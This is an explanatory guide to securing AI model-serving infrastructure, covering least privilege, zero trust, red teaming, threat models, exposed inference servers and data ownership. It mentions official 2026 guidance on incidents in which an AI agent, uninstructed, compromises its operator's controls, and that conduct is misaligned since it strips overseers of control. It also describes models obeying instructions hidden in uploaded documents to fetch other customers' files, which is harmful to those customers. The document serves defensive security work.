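# Securing AI infrastructure before launch: red teaming, least-privilege access and zero-trust design

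## The parts of a model-serving system and the three security ideas

AI infrastructure is the machines, software and stored data that run a trained AI model and deliver its answers to users. Much of it is ordinary computing, such as web servers, databases, storage and the accounts of the engineers who maintain them. The model is less ordinary because it consists of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run it. The data is also unusual because users submit long, private texts, so a single server may hold the secrets of several organisations at once.

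Securing a model-serving system before launch relies on three ideas that are older than large language models. Least privilege means deciding who and what may reach the model and the data, zero trust means building the system so that one break-in does not spread, and red teaming means then attacking the system to see whether the design holds.

### One request through the service

An invented company runs a service that answers questions from the staff of 200 business customers about documents those customers upload. Each customer is a tenant, meaning that it shares the same infrastructure with other customers. The service has one gateway, eight inference workers, a document-processing queue, a retrieval database, a weights store and a log store.

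An employee of one customer asks when a warehouse lease ends. The question goes first to the gateway, which receives outside requests, checks them and passes them on. The request includes the customer's credential, which is a key or a sign-in token. The gateway holds the list of customers, the means to verify their credentials, and a count of each customer's requests. The count can be used to limit requests, which protects both the budget and the model. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and AI developers, an attacker who can send unlimited queries may be able to reconstruct a model from its answers.

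The customer's credential stops at the gateway. To call an inference worker, the gateway presents a workload identity, a credential that proves which program, rather than which person, is making the request. It also attaches a short signed note that names the customer. The worker is a machine with accelerator chips and an inference server, the software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. The worker holds the model's weights in memory, along with the text of the questions it is currently answering.

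The model was not trained on the lease, so the worker has to look it up. It queries the retrieval database, which holds passages from all 200 customers' documents and an index for finding them by meaning. The worker presents its own workload identity and the gateway's note with the query. The database returns a few passages, the worker gives them to the model with the question, and the answer goes back through the gateway.

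The gateway and the worker each write a record to the log store, using credentials for that purpose. Depending on the settings, the logs may contain the full question, the passages and the answer, which makes them a second copy of customers' confidential data. Google warns that prompts can be much longer than ordinary web queries and may include emails or code.

### The parts users never see

When a worker starts, it copies the model from the weights store, using a credential that should only permit reading. Read access is enough to steal the model, while write access would let an attacker tamper with the file that every worker loads. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model's billions of numbers whether someone has altered them, and some model formats carry code as well as numbers. Google therefore recommends treating a model as a program.

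Document-processing workers take uploaded files from the queue, extract the text, cut it into passages and write these to the retrieval database. They need one credential for reading uploads and another for writing to the database. They probably handle the most dangerous material of any machines behind the gateway, because they constantly open files from outside the company with third-party software libraries, any of which may have a flaw.

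The control plane is the part of a cloud or cluster that creates, configures and stops everything else. In the invented service, it starts the workers and issues their workload identities. Engineers access it through personal accounts, and automated tools have their own accounts. An intruder who takes over the control plane needs almost no other credentials, because they can start a program and give it any identity.

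The last part is the build pipeline, which assembles the workers' software from the company's own code, outside libraries and a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch. Its credentials let it fetch source code and publish finished packages. A malicious change made here reaches all eight workers and looks like an official release. Model files pass through similar systems. Google describes a scenario in which one model infects a service that converts models between file formats, and the service then produces corrupted copies of other models.

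### Least privilege, zero trust and red teaming

Least privilege is the rule that each person, program or agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed. A document-processing worker, for example, must write passages to the retrieval database but has no reason to read other customers' passages. In a January discussion draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) applied the rule to users, services, models and pipelines. Programs outnumber people in a model-serving system and hold most of the access.

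Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every request and doesn't grant access just because a request comes from inside the network. The standard account is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It traces the idea to US military work on a design called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of defending only a network's outer edge. John Kindervag later coined the name at the research firm Forrester.

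Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the weakness of a single outer defence. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the terminal beyond it is trusted. If the gateway of the invented service does all the checking, everything inside the cluster is trusted in the same way. Some serving software makes this arrangement more likely because its default settings are meant for a trusted network. Zero trust moves the checkpoints close to each resource and keeps the trusted area behind each one as small as possible. At each checkpoint, a policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

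The publication has seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource that needs protection.
2. Secure all communication, and hold requests from inside the network to the same requirements as requests from outside.
3. Grant access one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to one resource must not bring access to another.
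4. Decide by a policy that takes current circumstances into account, such as the requester's identity, the software version on the machine, the time and any unusual behaviour.
5. Monitor the condition of every machine and program the organisation owns. Treat the compromised or unpatched ones differently, if necessary by refusing all their connections.
6. Verify identity and permission before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating both while the connection lasts.
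7. Collect as much information as possible about machines, traffic and access requests, and use it to improve the policy.

The zero-trust tenets leave a good deal to the designer. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, yet their third tenet grants access by session, and they accept that the check on a requester may have happened "sometime recently". An intruder who captures an eight-hour session could have access for most of a working day, unless something triggers a new check. Rose and colleagues also call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defence. They offer principles and do not measure how many break-ins the design prevents.

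The tenets also do not cover anonymous public use, since an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on strangers. They apply partly to registered customers. The invented company can require a second proof of identity when its customers sign in, but it cannot control how well they look after their laptops.

A red team is a group of people, sometimes aided by AI, who have permission to attack a system to test its defences. They try to reach a stated goal, such as copying the model's weights or reading one customer's documents from another customer's account.

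### One compromised worker

Suppose an intruder takes over one of the eight workers in the invented service. The worker's blast radius is everything the intruder could reach from there. In a carelessly designed version of the service, the worker has a database password that opens all 200 customers' documents, a storage credential that can overwrite the weights, and permission to read the logs. A flaw in one program would then let the intruder compromise nearly everything the company has promised to protect.

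Least privilege shortens that list before any attack happens. The worker may read only the model it serves, and only while starting up. It may add records to the log store but not read them. It may fetch passages from the retrieval database only for the customer whose question it is answering.

That last permission is of little use without enforcement, which zero trust provides. Even when a query comes from a machine inside the cluster, the database verifies the worker's identity and checks for the gateway's signed note, which names one customer and expires within a minute or so. If the intruder requests the documents of a customer with no question in progress, there is no valid note, so the database refuses and records the attempt. The two ideas overlap (*Zero Trust Architecture* includes least privilege in its definition of zero trust), but distinguishing them helps when something goes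 wrong, because the cause may be a rule that allows too much or a strict rule that nothing enforces.

So far, all of this exists only as settings and diagrams. To test it, the company gives a red team control of one worker and asks it to obtain a document belonging to a customer who has sent no requests that day. This is an assumed breach test, in which the attacker starts with control of one component or credential. The database may refuse every attempt, or the team may find a flaw that a review of the access policy would miss, such as a maintenance account left over from development that bypasses the check and whose password is stored in a file on every worker.

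A compromised worker can still do some damage even if everything works, because it must hold the weights in memory and see the questions and passages it handles. If the gateway assigns questions to the eight workers at random, the chance that a customer's questions all miss the compromised one is (7/8)ⁿ after *n* questions. That is about 7% after 20 questions and below 1% after 35. Once each of the 200 customers has asked 35 questions, the intruder will have seen something from all but about two of them, without making any request that a checkpoint should refuse. To limit the damage, the company needs egress control (limits on where a system may send data and how much) and quick detection. It may also need to replace workers often.

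### What each kind of test can find

In AI, "red teaming" often means trying to make a model say something it should not. Attacking the machines around the model is a different job, and both differ from more routine security testing. For illustration, assume the invented service has four flaws.

The inference workers run an old version of a library with a published vulnerability. A vulnerability scan should catch this because it compares installed versions and settings with lists of known problems. It can cover every machine each night at little cost, but it will usually miss mistakes that exist only in the company's own code.

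One such mistake is in the document download page, which checks that a user has signed in but not that the document belongs to the user's employer. It is not on any list of known problems. A penetration test, an authorised search for exploitable flaws in an agreed part of a system, has a good chance of finding it if that part includes the download page.

The third flaw spans several parts of the system. A document-processing worker can read a credential that belongs to the build pipeline, that credential also gives access to the weights store, and nobody receives an alert when someone copies out a large amount of data. Testers who examine each part separately might rate each of these problems as minor. An infrastructure red team trying to reach the weights follows the whole route. It also learns whether the staff notice, which the other kinds of test rarely measure.

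The model sometimes follows instructions that someone has hidden in an uploaded document. Model red teaming looks for this sort of behaviour by feeding the model hostile input, but it cannot show whether the retrieval database would reject an improper query. Wherever software acts on the model's output, the access rules have to hold whatever the model writes. For example, if the model can choose which documents to fetch, hidden instructions might cause it to request documents it should not have access to.

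### Official guidance, and a change of name

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, released in April 2024, is an early official statement on this work. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) AI security centre wrote it with the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It builds on the deployment and operation chapters of an earlier international document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.

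The guidance covers less than its title suggests. The agencies wrote it for organisations that run AI systems developed by others, on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value are high. It would apply to the invented company if the company obtained its model from another developer and ran it in either setting. It does not cover a business that only uses an AI service run by others, and a business that trains its own model would need the earlier guidelines for design and development.

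Within that scope, NSA and its partners recommend least privilege and zero trust, which assumes that a break-in is inevitable or has already happened. They want two people to approve privileged access to the weights, and one person to be accountable for the security of both the AI system and the whole organisation. They also recommend penetration tests by outside experts on systems that are ready to deploy, adversarial testing of models after modification, and continuous scans for tampering, but they do not explain how these tests differ.

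In 2024 the agencies were mostly worried about outsiders, but by October 2026 they also had to consider incidents caused by the AI system itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

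The newer document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). President Donald Trump told federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the legal definition of AI stays the same and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on department websites in early December. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability, but in a US security document written since the order, an "SI system" may be a program that sorts job applications.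 Anyone looking for official guidance now has to search for both terms.

The new name also covers NIST's unfinished overlays for AI systems. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a large catalogue of safeguards for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one type of technology by selecting controls, changing them and adding instructions, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. In 2025 NIST began work on overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

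Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had an annotated outline for predictive AI and planned to release the first two drafts by the quarter that ended in June. In early December the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still said the agency "will develop" the overlays and listed no public draft. The January plan was to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting. The overlay on generative AI, the one that fits the invented service, was third in the order of release. A company that launches such a service before then has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

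## Listing what must be protected, who might attack it and what is exposed

A company that has to adapt general guidance to its own service should start with a threat model, a written account of what the service must protect, who might attack it and what would happen if they succeeded. To build one, the company lists its assets, draws the trust boundaries, names the attackers, writes down the harmful outcomes and ranks them. The company can then decide which safeguards to pay for first, and the red team can take its goals from the top of the ranking.

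### The five steps, applied to the invented service

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would hurt the company or its customers. The team records where every copy of each asset is stored, because an attacker needs to reach only the least protected copy. A customer's lease, for example, is in the upload storage, the processing queue and the retrieval database. If anyone has asked about it, parts of it are probably in the logs too.

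A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts of a system that should not accept each other's input without checking it. The boundary between the internet and the gateway is obvious, but others do not appear on a network diagram, such as the one between an uploaded file and the software library that opens it, or between two customers' passages in the same database. For each boundary, the team writes down what crosses it and what checks the crossing. Any unchecked crossing is a problem the team can identify this way before running any tests.

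It helps to describe attackers by the access they start with. A stranger has only an internet connection, a customer has a valid account, a former contractor may still have a working key, and an engineer can reach the control plane.

The description of a harmful outcome should specify who does what to which asset. A red team can test whether "a user at one customer reads another customer's contracts", but "data breach" is too vague to test. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, offers a starting list for outcomes that involve abuse of the service. Using a fictional AI provider, Lee sorts abuse into eight types, including the use of stolen keys and floods of requests that use up computing capacity, and assigns each type a responsible team and a cost if that team misses it. Lee's dataset is synthetic, so the list is useful for thinking of outcomes but not for estimating how often they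 happen.

In this ranking, the invented company licenses its model from a developer that keeps the weights secret. The scores, also invented, run from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Asset | Where copies exist | Harmful outcome | Likely attacker | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Weights store, memory of eight workers | Someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere | Criminal group, insider | 1 | 3 |
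| Customer documents | Upload storage, queue, retrieval database | One customer reads another's contracts | Another customer, criminal group | 2 | 3 |
| Prompts and logs | Workers' memory, log store | Someone searches months of private questions | Insider, criminal group | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | Gateway, workers, build pipeline, laptops | An outsider signs in as the build pipeline | Opportunistic intruder | 3 | 3 |
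| Computing capacity | Eight workers, cloud account | A stranger runs their own work at the company's expense | Opportunistic intruder | 3 | 1 |

Multiplying likelihood by harm ranks credentials first, with a score of 9, which makes sense because a stolen credential can lead to everything else in the table. Customer documents are second, with 6. But the method is crude, because it gives weights and computing capacity the same score of 3. Stolen computing time shows up on a bill and stops when the company changes a key, but nobody can take back copied weights. The team should separately review any outcome it could not reverse, whatever its score.

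### RAND's five security levels

The term "criminal group" could mean two teenagers or a business with a payroll. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) defined such terms more precisely. It sorted attacks into five kinds according to the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

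| Level | Attacks it should stop | What the attacker has | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
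| SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
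| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

To decide which safeguards belong in each level, RAND interviewed about 30 experts and compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1 for some attackers, RAND generally put the safeguard against it in the level meant to stop the weakest of those attackers.

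The scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a popular target will face many. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

RAND says its lists of safeguards are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels cover only theft, so a company that meets one could still suffer tampering or an outage.

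RAND does not say which level a particular model needs. A team has to ask who would want the weights badly enough to spend the amounts in the table, what those people could do with them, and how much expense and inconvenience the safeguards would bring. The invented company's licensed model might interest criminals who could sell it. The company's own engineers can also access it, and SL2 does not cover insiders, so SL3 is a sensible target. The model's developer may also require a particular level in the licence. If the model were free to download, the company would not need to keep its copies secret, but it would still have to protect them from tampering.

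RAND generally recommends properly implementing one security level before spending on the next. But an organisation that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start early on measures that take a long time, such as changes to a data centre.

The levels have changed little since 2024. RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgements and material in an appendix. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They keep the five kinds of attacker and the levels for weights, and add a parallel set of levels for know-how. They also say that an organisation may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques.

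By the same reasoning, the invented company should make a separate choice for its customers' documents. RAND's descriptions of attackers apply well enough to those documents, but not all of its safeguards do, because RAND had in mind very large files that few people need to read in full. A limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a terabyte of weights would not stop someone stealing a lease.

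### What AI adds to an attacker's speed and reach

The budgets and team sizes in RAND's table date from 2024, and AI has since changed what attackers can do with them. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), finds that AI has increased the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. Attackers use it to write convincing phishing messages, choose targets more precisely, and work faster and on a larger scale. More recently, they have started using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

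GAO gives two examples from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign, and reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. In June, investigators described a laboratory where AI agents read security research, turned it into new attack techniques and tested malicious code against different security products to see what would escape detection.

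GAO based its assessment on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, and it took both examples from industry reports. Its summary doesn't quantify the gain in speed, but a team using RAND's categories should probably assume that one person with $1,000 can now try many more targets than in 2024. That matters most for the simplest attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered exposed credentials and misconfigured systems exploitable even by the weakest attackers, because those attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The February campaign also depended more on such mistakes than on skill.

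### Why inference software ends up on the open internet

Some AI services require no credentials, so a stranger can use them without exploiting a software flaw. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) trace this to a recurring pattern in which developers of serving tools assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, has a control dashboard with no authentication by design, because its developers assume that a firewall surrounds the cluster. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default. To share it with other users, operators follow the documentation and change one setting, after which it accepts requests from any network that can reach the machine.

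These choices are reasonable on a laptop or in an isolated research cluster, where a password would be a nuisance with little benefit. They become dangerous when someone moves the same software to a cloud machine with a public address, or runs it in a container whose network settings let outside traffic through. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) add in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that many tools with an authentication option leave it off by default or document it poorly. They also describe Ollama as public by default, but that seems to be a mistake. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that it is local by default, as does SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, in *Silent Brothers*.

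Hou and colleagues measured how much of this software the public can reach. They chose 15 frameworks and identified signs of each, such as its usual port or the title of its web page. They searched for those signs in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and checked a subset of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 ran Ollama. Just over 40% of the services (129,811) used plain HTTP, which has no encryption, so anyone on the route between user and server could read or alter the traffic.

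Hou and colleagues tested authentication by sending requests without credentials to a sample of services for each framework, a few hundred where there were enough. They took 158 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts particular kinds of request, from the frameworks' documentation, and left out two frameworks that lacked standard endpoints. Of the sampled Ollama services, 80.47% responded, compared with 13.98% for Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code interactively, 2.76% for the inference server vLLM, and 0.52% for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with Ollama.

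Hou and colleagues give no overall response rate, but multiplying each framework's rate by its number of services suggests that about 133,000 services would have responded, about 94% of them running Ollama. The study is therefore strong evidence about Ollama but much weaker evidence about inference software in general.

A response also does not mean an attacker could take over the machine. In the Jupyter sample, every request for files or running sessions failed, and only a system-information endpoint answered. The Ollama sample was more open, with 75% listing the installed models and 57% responding to requests to generate text.

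The 320,102 figure is a count of services, not of careless companies. In one case, 6,206 services under a single domain name shared two IP addresses. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, some of which may be unrelated to language models.

Other scans give different figures, partly because they look in different places. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, an early 2026 study by a company that sells exposure scanning, sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% answered. That is well below the 57% in the earlier study, but the two studies sampled different servers, so the gap does not show that operators have become more careful. Marr found servers through website names containing terms such as "ai" or "llm", whereas more than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name. Servers with domain names are probably better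 maintained.

The number of AI tools exposed to the internet seems to be growing quickly. The internet-scanning company Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 IP addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025.

Software that lets models use outside tools has a similar problem. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and other services. Zhou (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which offered their tools without authentication. A stranger who uses an unprotected chatbot mostly consumes its owner's computing time, but one who can call a company's tools may be able to read its files or change its records.

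### InferD and the credential harvester

Scans show what attackers could reach, but not what they do once they reach it. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot called InferD to collect some evidence of this behavior. A honeypot is a decoy with no genuine users, so every contact with it is worth studying.

InferD is a decoy that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, a Jupyter notebook and several commercial AI interfaces. It contains no model and replies with prewritten answers that vary slightly. It records whatever visitors ask it to run but doesn't run it. An operating system rule also blocks new outgoing connections, so an intruder could not use the decoy to attack anyone else even if its software had a bug. However, an attacker can discover that no model is answering by asking a question with a checkable answer.

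The designers had five kinds of visitor in mind: scanners that probe every machine, visitors who catalogue models and software versions, people trying out stolen keys, people exploiting particular flaws, and AI agents that work through several steps. This list could serve as a checklist for naming attackers in a threat model.

The decoy ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised it. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. Many belonged to recognised scanning services. Nearly two-thirds of all requests were for the list of models or the front page.

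Three sources behaved differently, together sending 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests on to many AI providers and so tends to hold keys for several of them. Each request carried a credential-harvesting program that would have searched a real gateway for AI provider keys, cloud account keys and the machine's own cloud identity. Its author designed it to hide the stolen keys in an ordinary-looking reply to the original request. A defender watching only for unusual outgoing connections would miss that, so defenders also need to inspect the replies. A second version appeared three days later, with new parts aimed at Microsoft's Azure cloud and at Kubernetes, the software that manages many clusters.

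Three sources are enough to establish that such a tool exists and that somebody is developing it, but not how common it is. All three sent the same unusual software label, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single operator. Hammouchi and Lenzini call the deployment a check that the instrument works, not a measurement of attacks in general.

The absence of some attacks is equally hard to interpret. Nobody used the fake credentials planted in the decoy, and no AI agent carried out a multi-step session. But the researchers had not placed the fake credentials where thieves look for them, and a skilled attacker might have recognised the decoy and left. For the invented company, the finding supports scoring credentials high in the asset table and counting the gateway as a store of valuable keys.

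### What inventories leave out

An asset list copied from an architecture diagram shows what the designers meant to build and may miss anything added later. The invented company's diagram shows eight inference workers, but there may be a ninth. An engineer might have started it to try a new model, opened it to the internet so that a colleague could use it from home, and then moved to another project. Marr found several exposed tools whose owners clearly thought they were internal.

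Test endpoints are hard to list partly because many exist only briefly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. SentinelLABS, which tracked 175,108 Ollama machines over 293 days, saw 36% of them only once. An endpoint that exists for three days has only a 3 in 7 chance of being there when a weekly scan runs. The control plane records every machine it starts, so a daily export of those records would catch most of the machines the scan misses.

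Notebooks are easy to overlook because engineers think of them as scratch paper. But a notebook runs code next to live data, and people often paste a password into one to get something working. Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of each attempt to improve a model, often store the resulting model files too. A company can guard its weights store closely and still have last month's version of the model in a tracker that every engineer can read. RAND treats such less secure copies as a separate route to the weights that stays open however good the other defences are. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, some AI developers still have weights on researchers' own laptops.

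Copied datasets can be the hardest assets to find because scans for running systems don't detect them. Suppose an engineer at the invented company exports 500 real customer questions, with the passages that answered them, to test a change to the retrieval database. The engineer saves the file in a personal storage folder, where the gateway doesn't protect it. When one of those customers leaves and asks the company to delete its documents, nobody remembers the file.

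To find what its inventory misses, the company can compare lists that different systems produce independently, such as the control plane's record of running machines, the cloud bill, the list of credentials it has issued, its registered domain names and an external scan of its addresses. Anything that appears on one list and not on the others needs an explanation. Each entry in the final inventory should have a named owner and, if it is temporary, an end date. The company should switch off whatever nobody claims. To find copied datasets, it can create a fictitious customer in the live service, give it documents containing a distinctive made-up phrase, and search every storage account for that phrase a few months later.

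## Dividing responsibility for data safeguards between security teams and AI engineers

Naming an owner is harder for data than for machines because data keeps moving between teams. For example, an engineer who exports 500 real customer questions to a personal folder knows what the file contains but may not realise how little protection the folder offers. The security team is aware of the folder's weaknesses but doesn't know the file exists.

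### Why the work falls between two groups

AI engineers know where data flows and what a model needs to answer well. They can explain why the retrieval database holds whole passages and what would stop working if the logs left out answers. Security staff know how intruders get in and how to restrict access, and they can usually stop a release. Google wrote its primer for both groups because few people outside AI development understand how these systems fit together, and developers may not see how their choices affect security.

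*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes two earlier interview studies that suggest a wide gap in security skills and awareness. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and found that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritised functionality. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so awareness may have improved since.

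Training would not solve the whole problem, because some teams do not want the job. Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially the paperwork, and thought another department should handle it. According to earlier research cited in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), governance often falls to informal "compliance champions" who translate between lawyers and engineers but lack resources and formal authority. These findings concern compliance in general, but teams are probably reluctant to take responsibility for data security too.

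### Two data stores left open

On 20 July 2020, a link for downloading image-recognition models appeared in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI researchers. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link open files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The cloud security company Wiz found the link three years later and described it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, instead of only the models. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have put malicious code into models other researchers were downloading.

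The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021, but a day after that date someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft shut off access within two days. Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

Dividing responsibility includes deciding who should approve links that share files outside the company and who decides that a warning is a false alarm. Azure administrators had no list of the tokens in these links, because the user's own browser created them and Azure kept no record. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link in this case, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. The mistake is easy to imagine, since a public link in a public repository looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what else is in the storage account. The researchers were better placed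 to know what the account contained, and the security staff were better placed to know why exposing it mattered.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz examined the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats and API keys (credentials that programs use to call a service) in plain text. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek promptly secured it after Wiz reported the exposure.

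Logs often have no clear owner. Engineers create them to find faults, and the security team uses them to investigate break-ins, so each group may assume the other is protecting them. One of the two addresses that led to DeepSeek's database began with "dev", which suggests that engineers had set it up for development, though Wiz does not say who ran it. Someone also needed to decide whether the logs should contain chats and keys. A password would have kept strangers out of the database, but every employee with access could still have read the chats and keys.

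Wiz concluded from both cases that security teams should work closely with AI teams and be able to see clearly what those teams build. Wiz sells products that help them do this, so it has an interest in that advice. However, Microsoft confirmed the main facts of its case and later expanded its scanning. Most public information about the DeepSeek exposure comes from Wiz.

### From collection to deletion

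The most detailed official advice on this subject is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the NSA published with its partners from the 2024 guidance, except Canada. It extends that guidance to the data used to train and run AI systems. Its ten practices include tracking where data came from, encrypting it, classifying it by sensitivity and deleting it securely. The agencies address the practices to "system owners" and leave each organisation to decide which team does what.

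Before assigning the work, the invented company needs to know which safeguards apply to each kind of data. These kinds include fine-tuning data, which are examples used to adjust an existing model, and evaluation data, which are questions used to measure how well the model performs.

| Data | When it arrives | While in storage or use | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer documents | Scan the file and record which customer sent it | Encrypt it and show its passages only to that customer | Delete the upload, passages and index entries together |
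| Prompts | Accept them only from signed-in users over encrypted connections | Hold them in memory only while answering | Clear them from memory once the answer is sent |
| Outputs | Give them the same sensitivity label as the documents behind them | Return them only to the person who asked | Clear them from memory with the prompt |
| Logs | Record only approved fields and remove secrets first | Restrict searches and record who makes them | Delete them automatically on a set date |
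| Fine-tuning data | Check permission and record the source | Sign each version so that tampering shows | Delete it and trace the models trained on it |
| Evaluation data | Use invented or masked examples where possible | Keep it in managed storage | Delete it on its end date |

It is easy to forget to label outputs. NSA and its partners advise that outputs should generally have the same classification as the inputs. An answer that summarises a confidential lease is as sensitive as the lease, even if it doesn't quote it.

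Retention periods are harder to agree on because security staff have reasons to keep data as well as to delete it. In the 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners recommended logging inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and keeping backups that nobody can alter. They also called for irretrievable deletion when a process that exposes data or models has finished. An investigator tracing a slow break-in may need months of logs, while a customer wants its confidential questions deleted within weeks.

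The invented company can satisfy most of both needs by keeping two sets of logs. The first records who asked each question and when, which documents the service retrieved, and how much data it returned. It contains no text from the questions or answers, and the company keeps it for a year in a form that nobody can change. The second contains the text, and the company deletes it after 30 days. After that, an investigator can still see which documents an intruder reached but not what the intruder asked.

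Backups extend retention periods. If the company keeps text logs for 30 days and each backup for 35, a question logged on day 0 will still be in the backup made on day 30, which lasts until day 65. A promise to delete everything within 60 days would be false, even though both settings work as intended. AI engineers might choose the first setting and the platform team the second, so someone has to add the two periods together.

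Secrets are best removed before logging, because a later clean-up will miss copies already in backups. The logging software should record only a short list of approved fields, leaving out the credentials that accompany each request. Those fields may still contain secrets that users paste into their questions. Pattern-matching software can find many of these, especially keys with a recognisable format, but it is less reliable at detecting an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. If users paste in ten secrets a day and the software catches 95% of them, about 15 will remain in the logs after 30 days, which is one reason to restrict access even to cleaned logs.

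The company needs to know where each item of fine-tuning and evaluation data came from and what has happened to it since. Google uses "lineage" for records of the datasets, the changes made to them and the models that resulted. Its term "provenance" is broader and includes details of the machines involved and cryptographic signatures for inputs and outputs. NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. A signature shows who made a change and reveals later tampering, but it cannot show that the data was accurate or that the company had permission to use it. An AI engineer or a lawyer has to check those separately.

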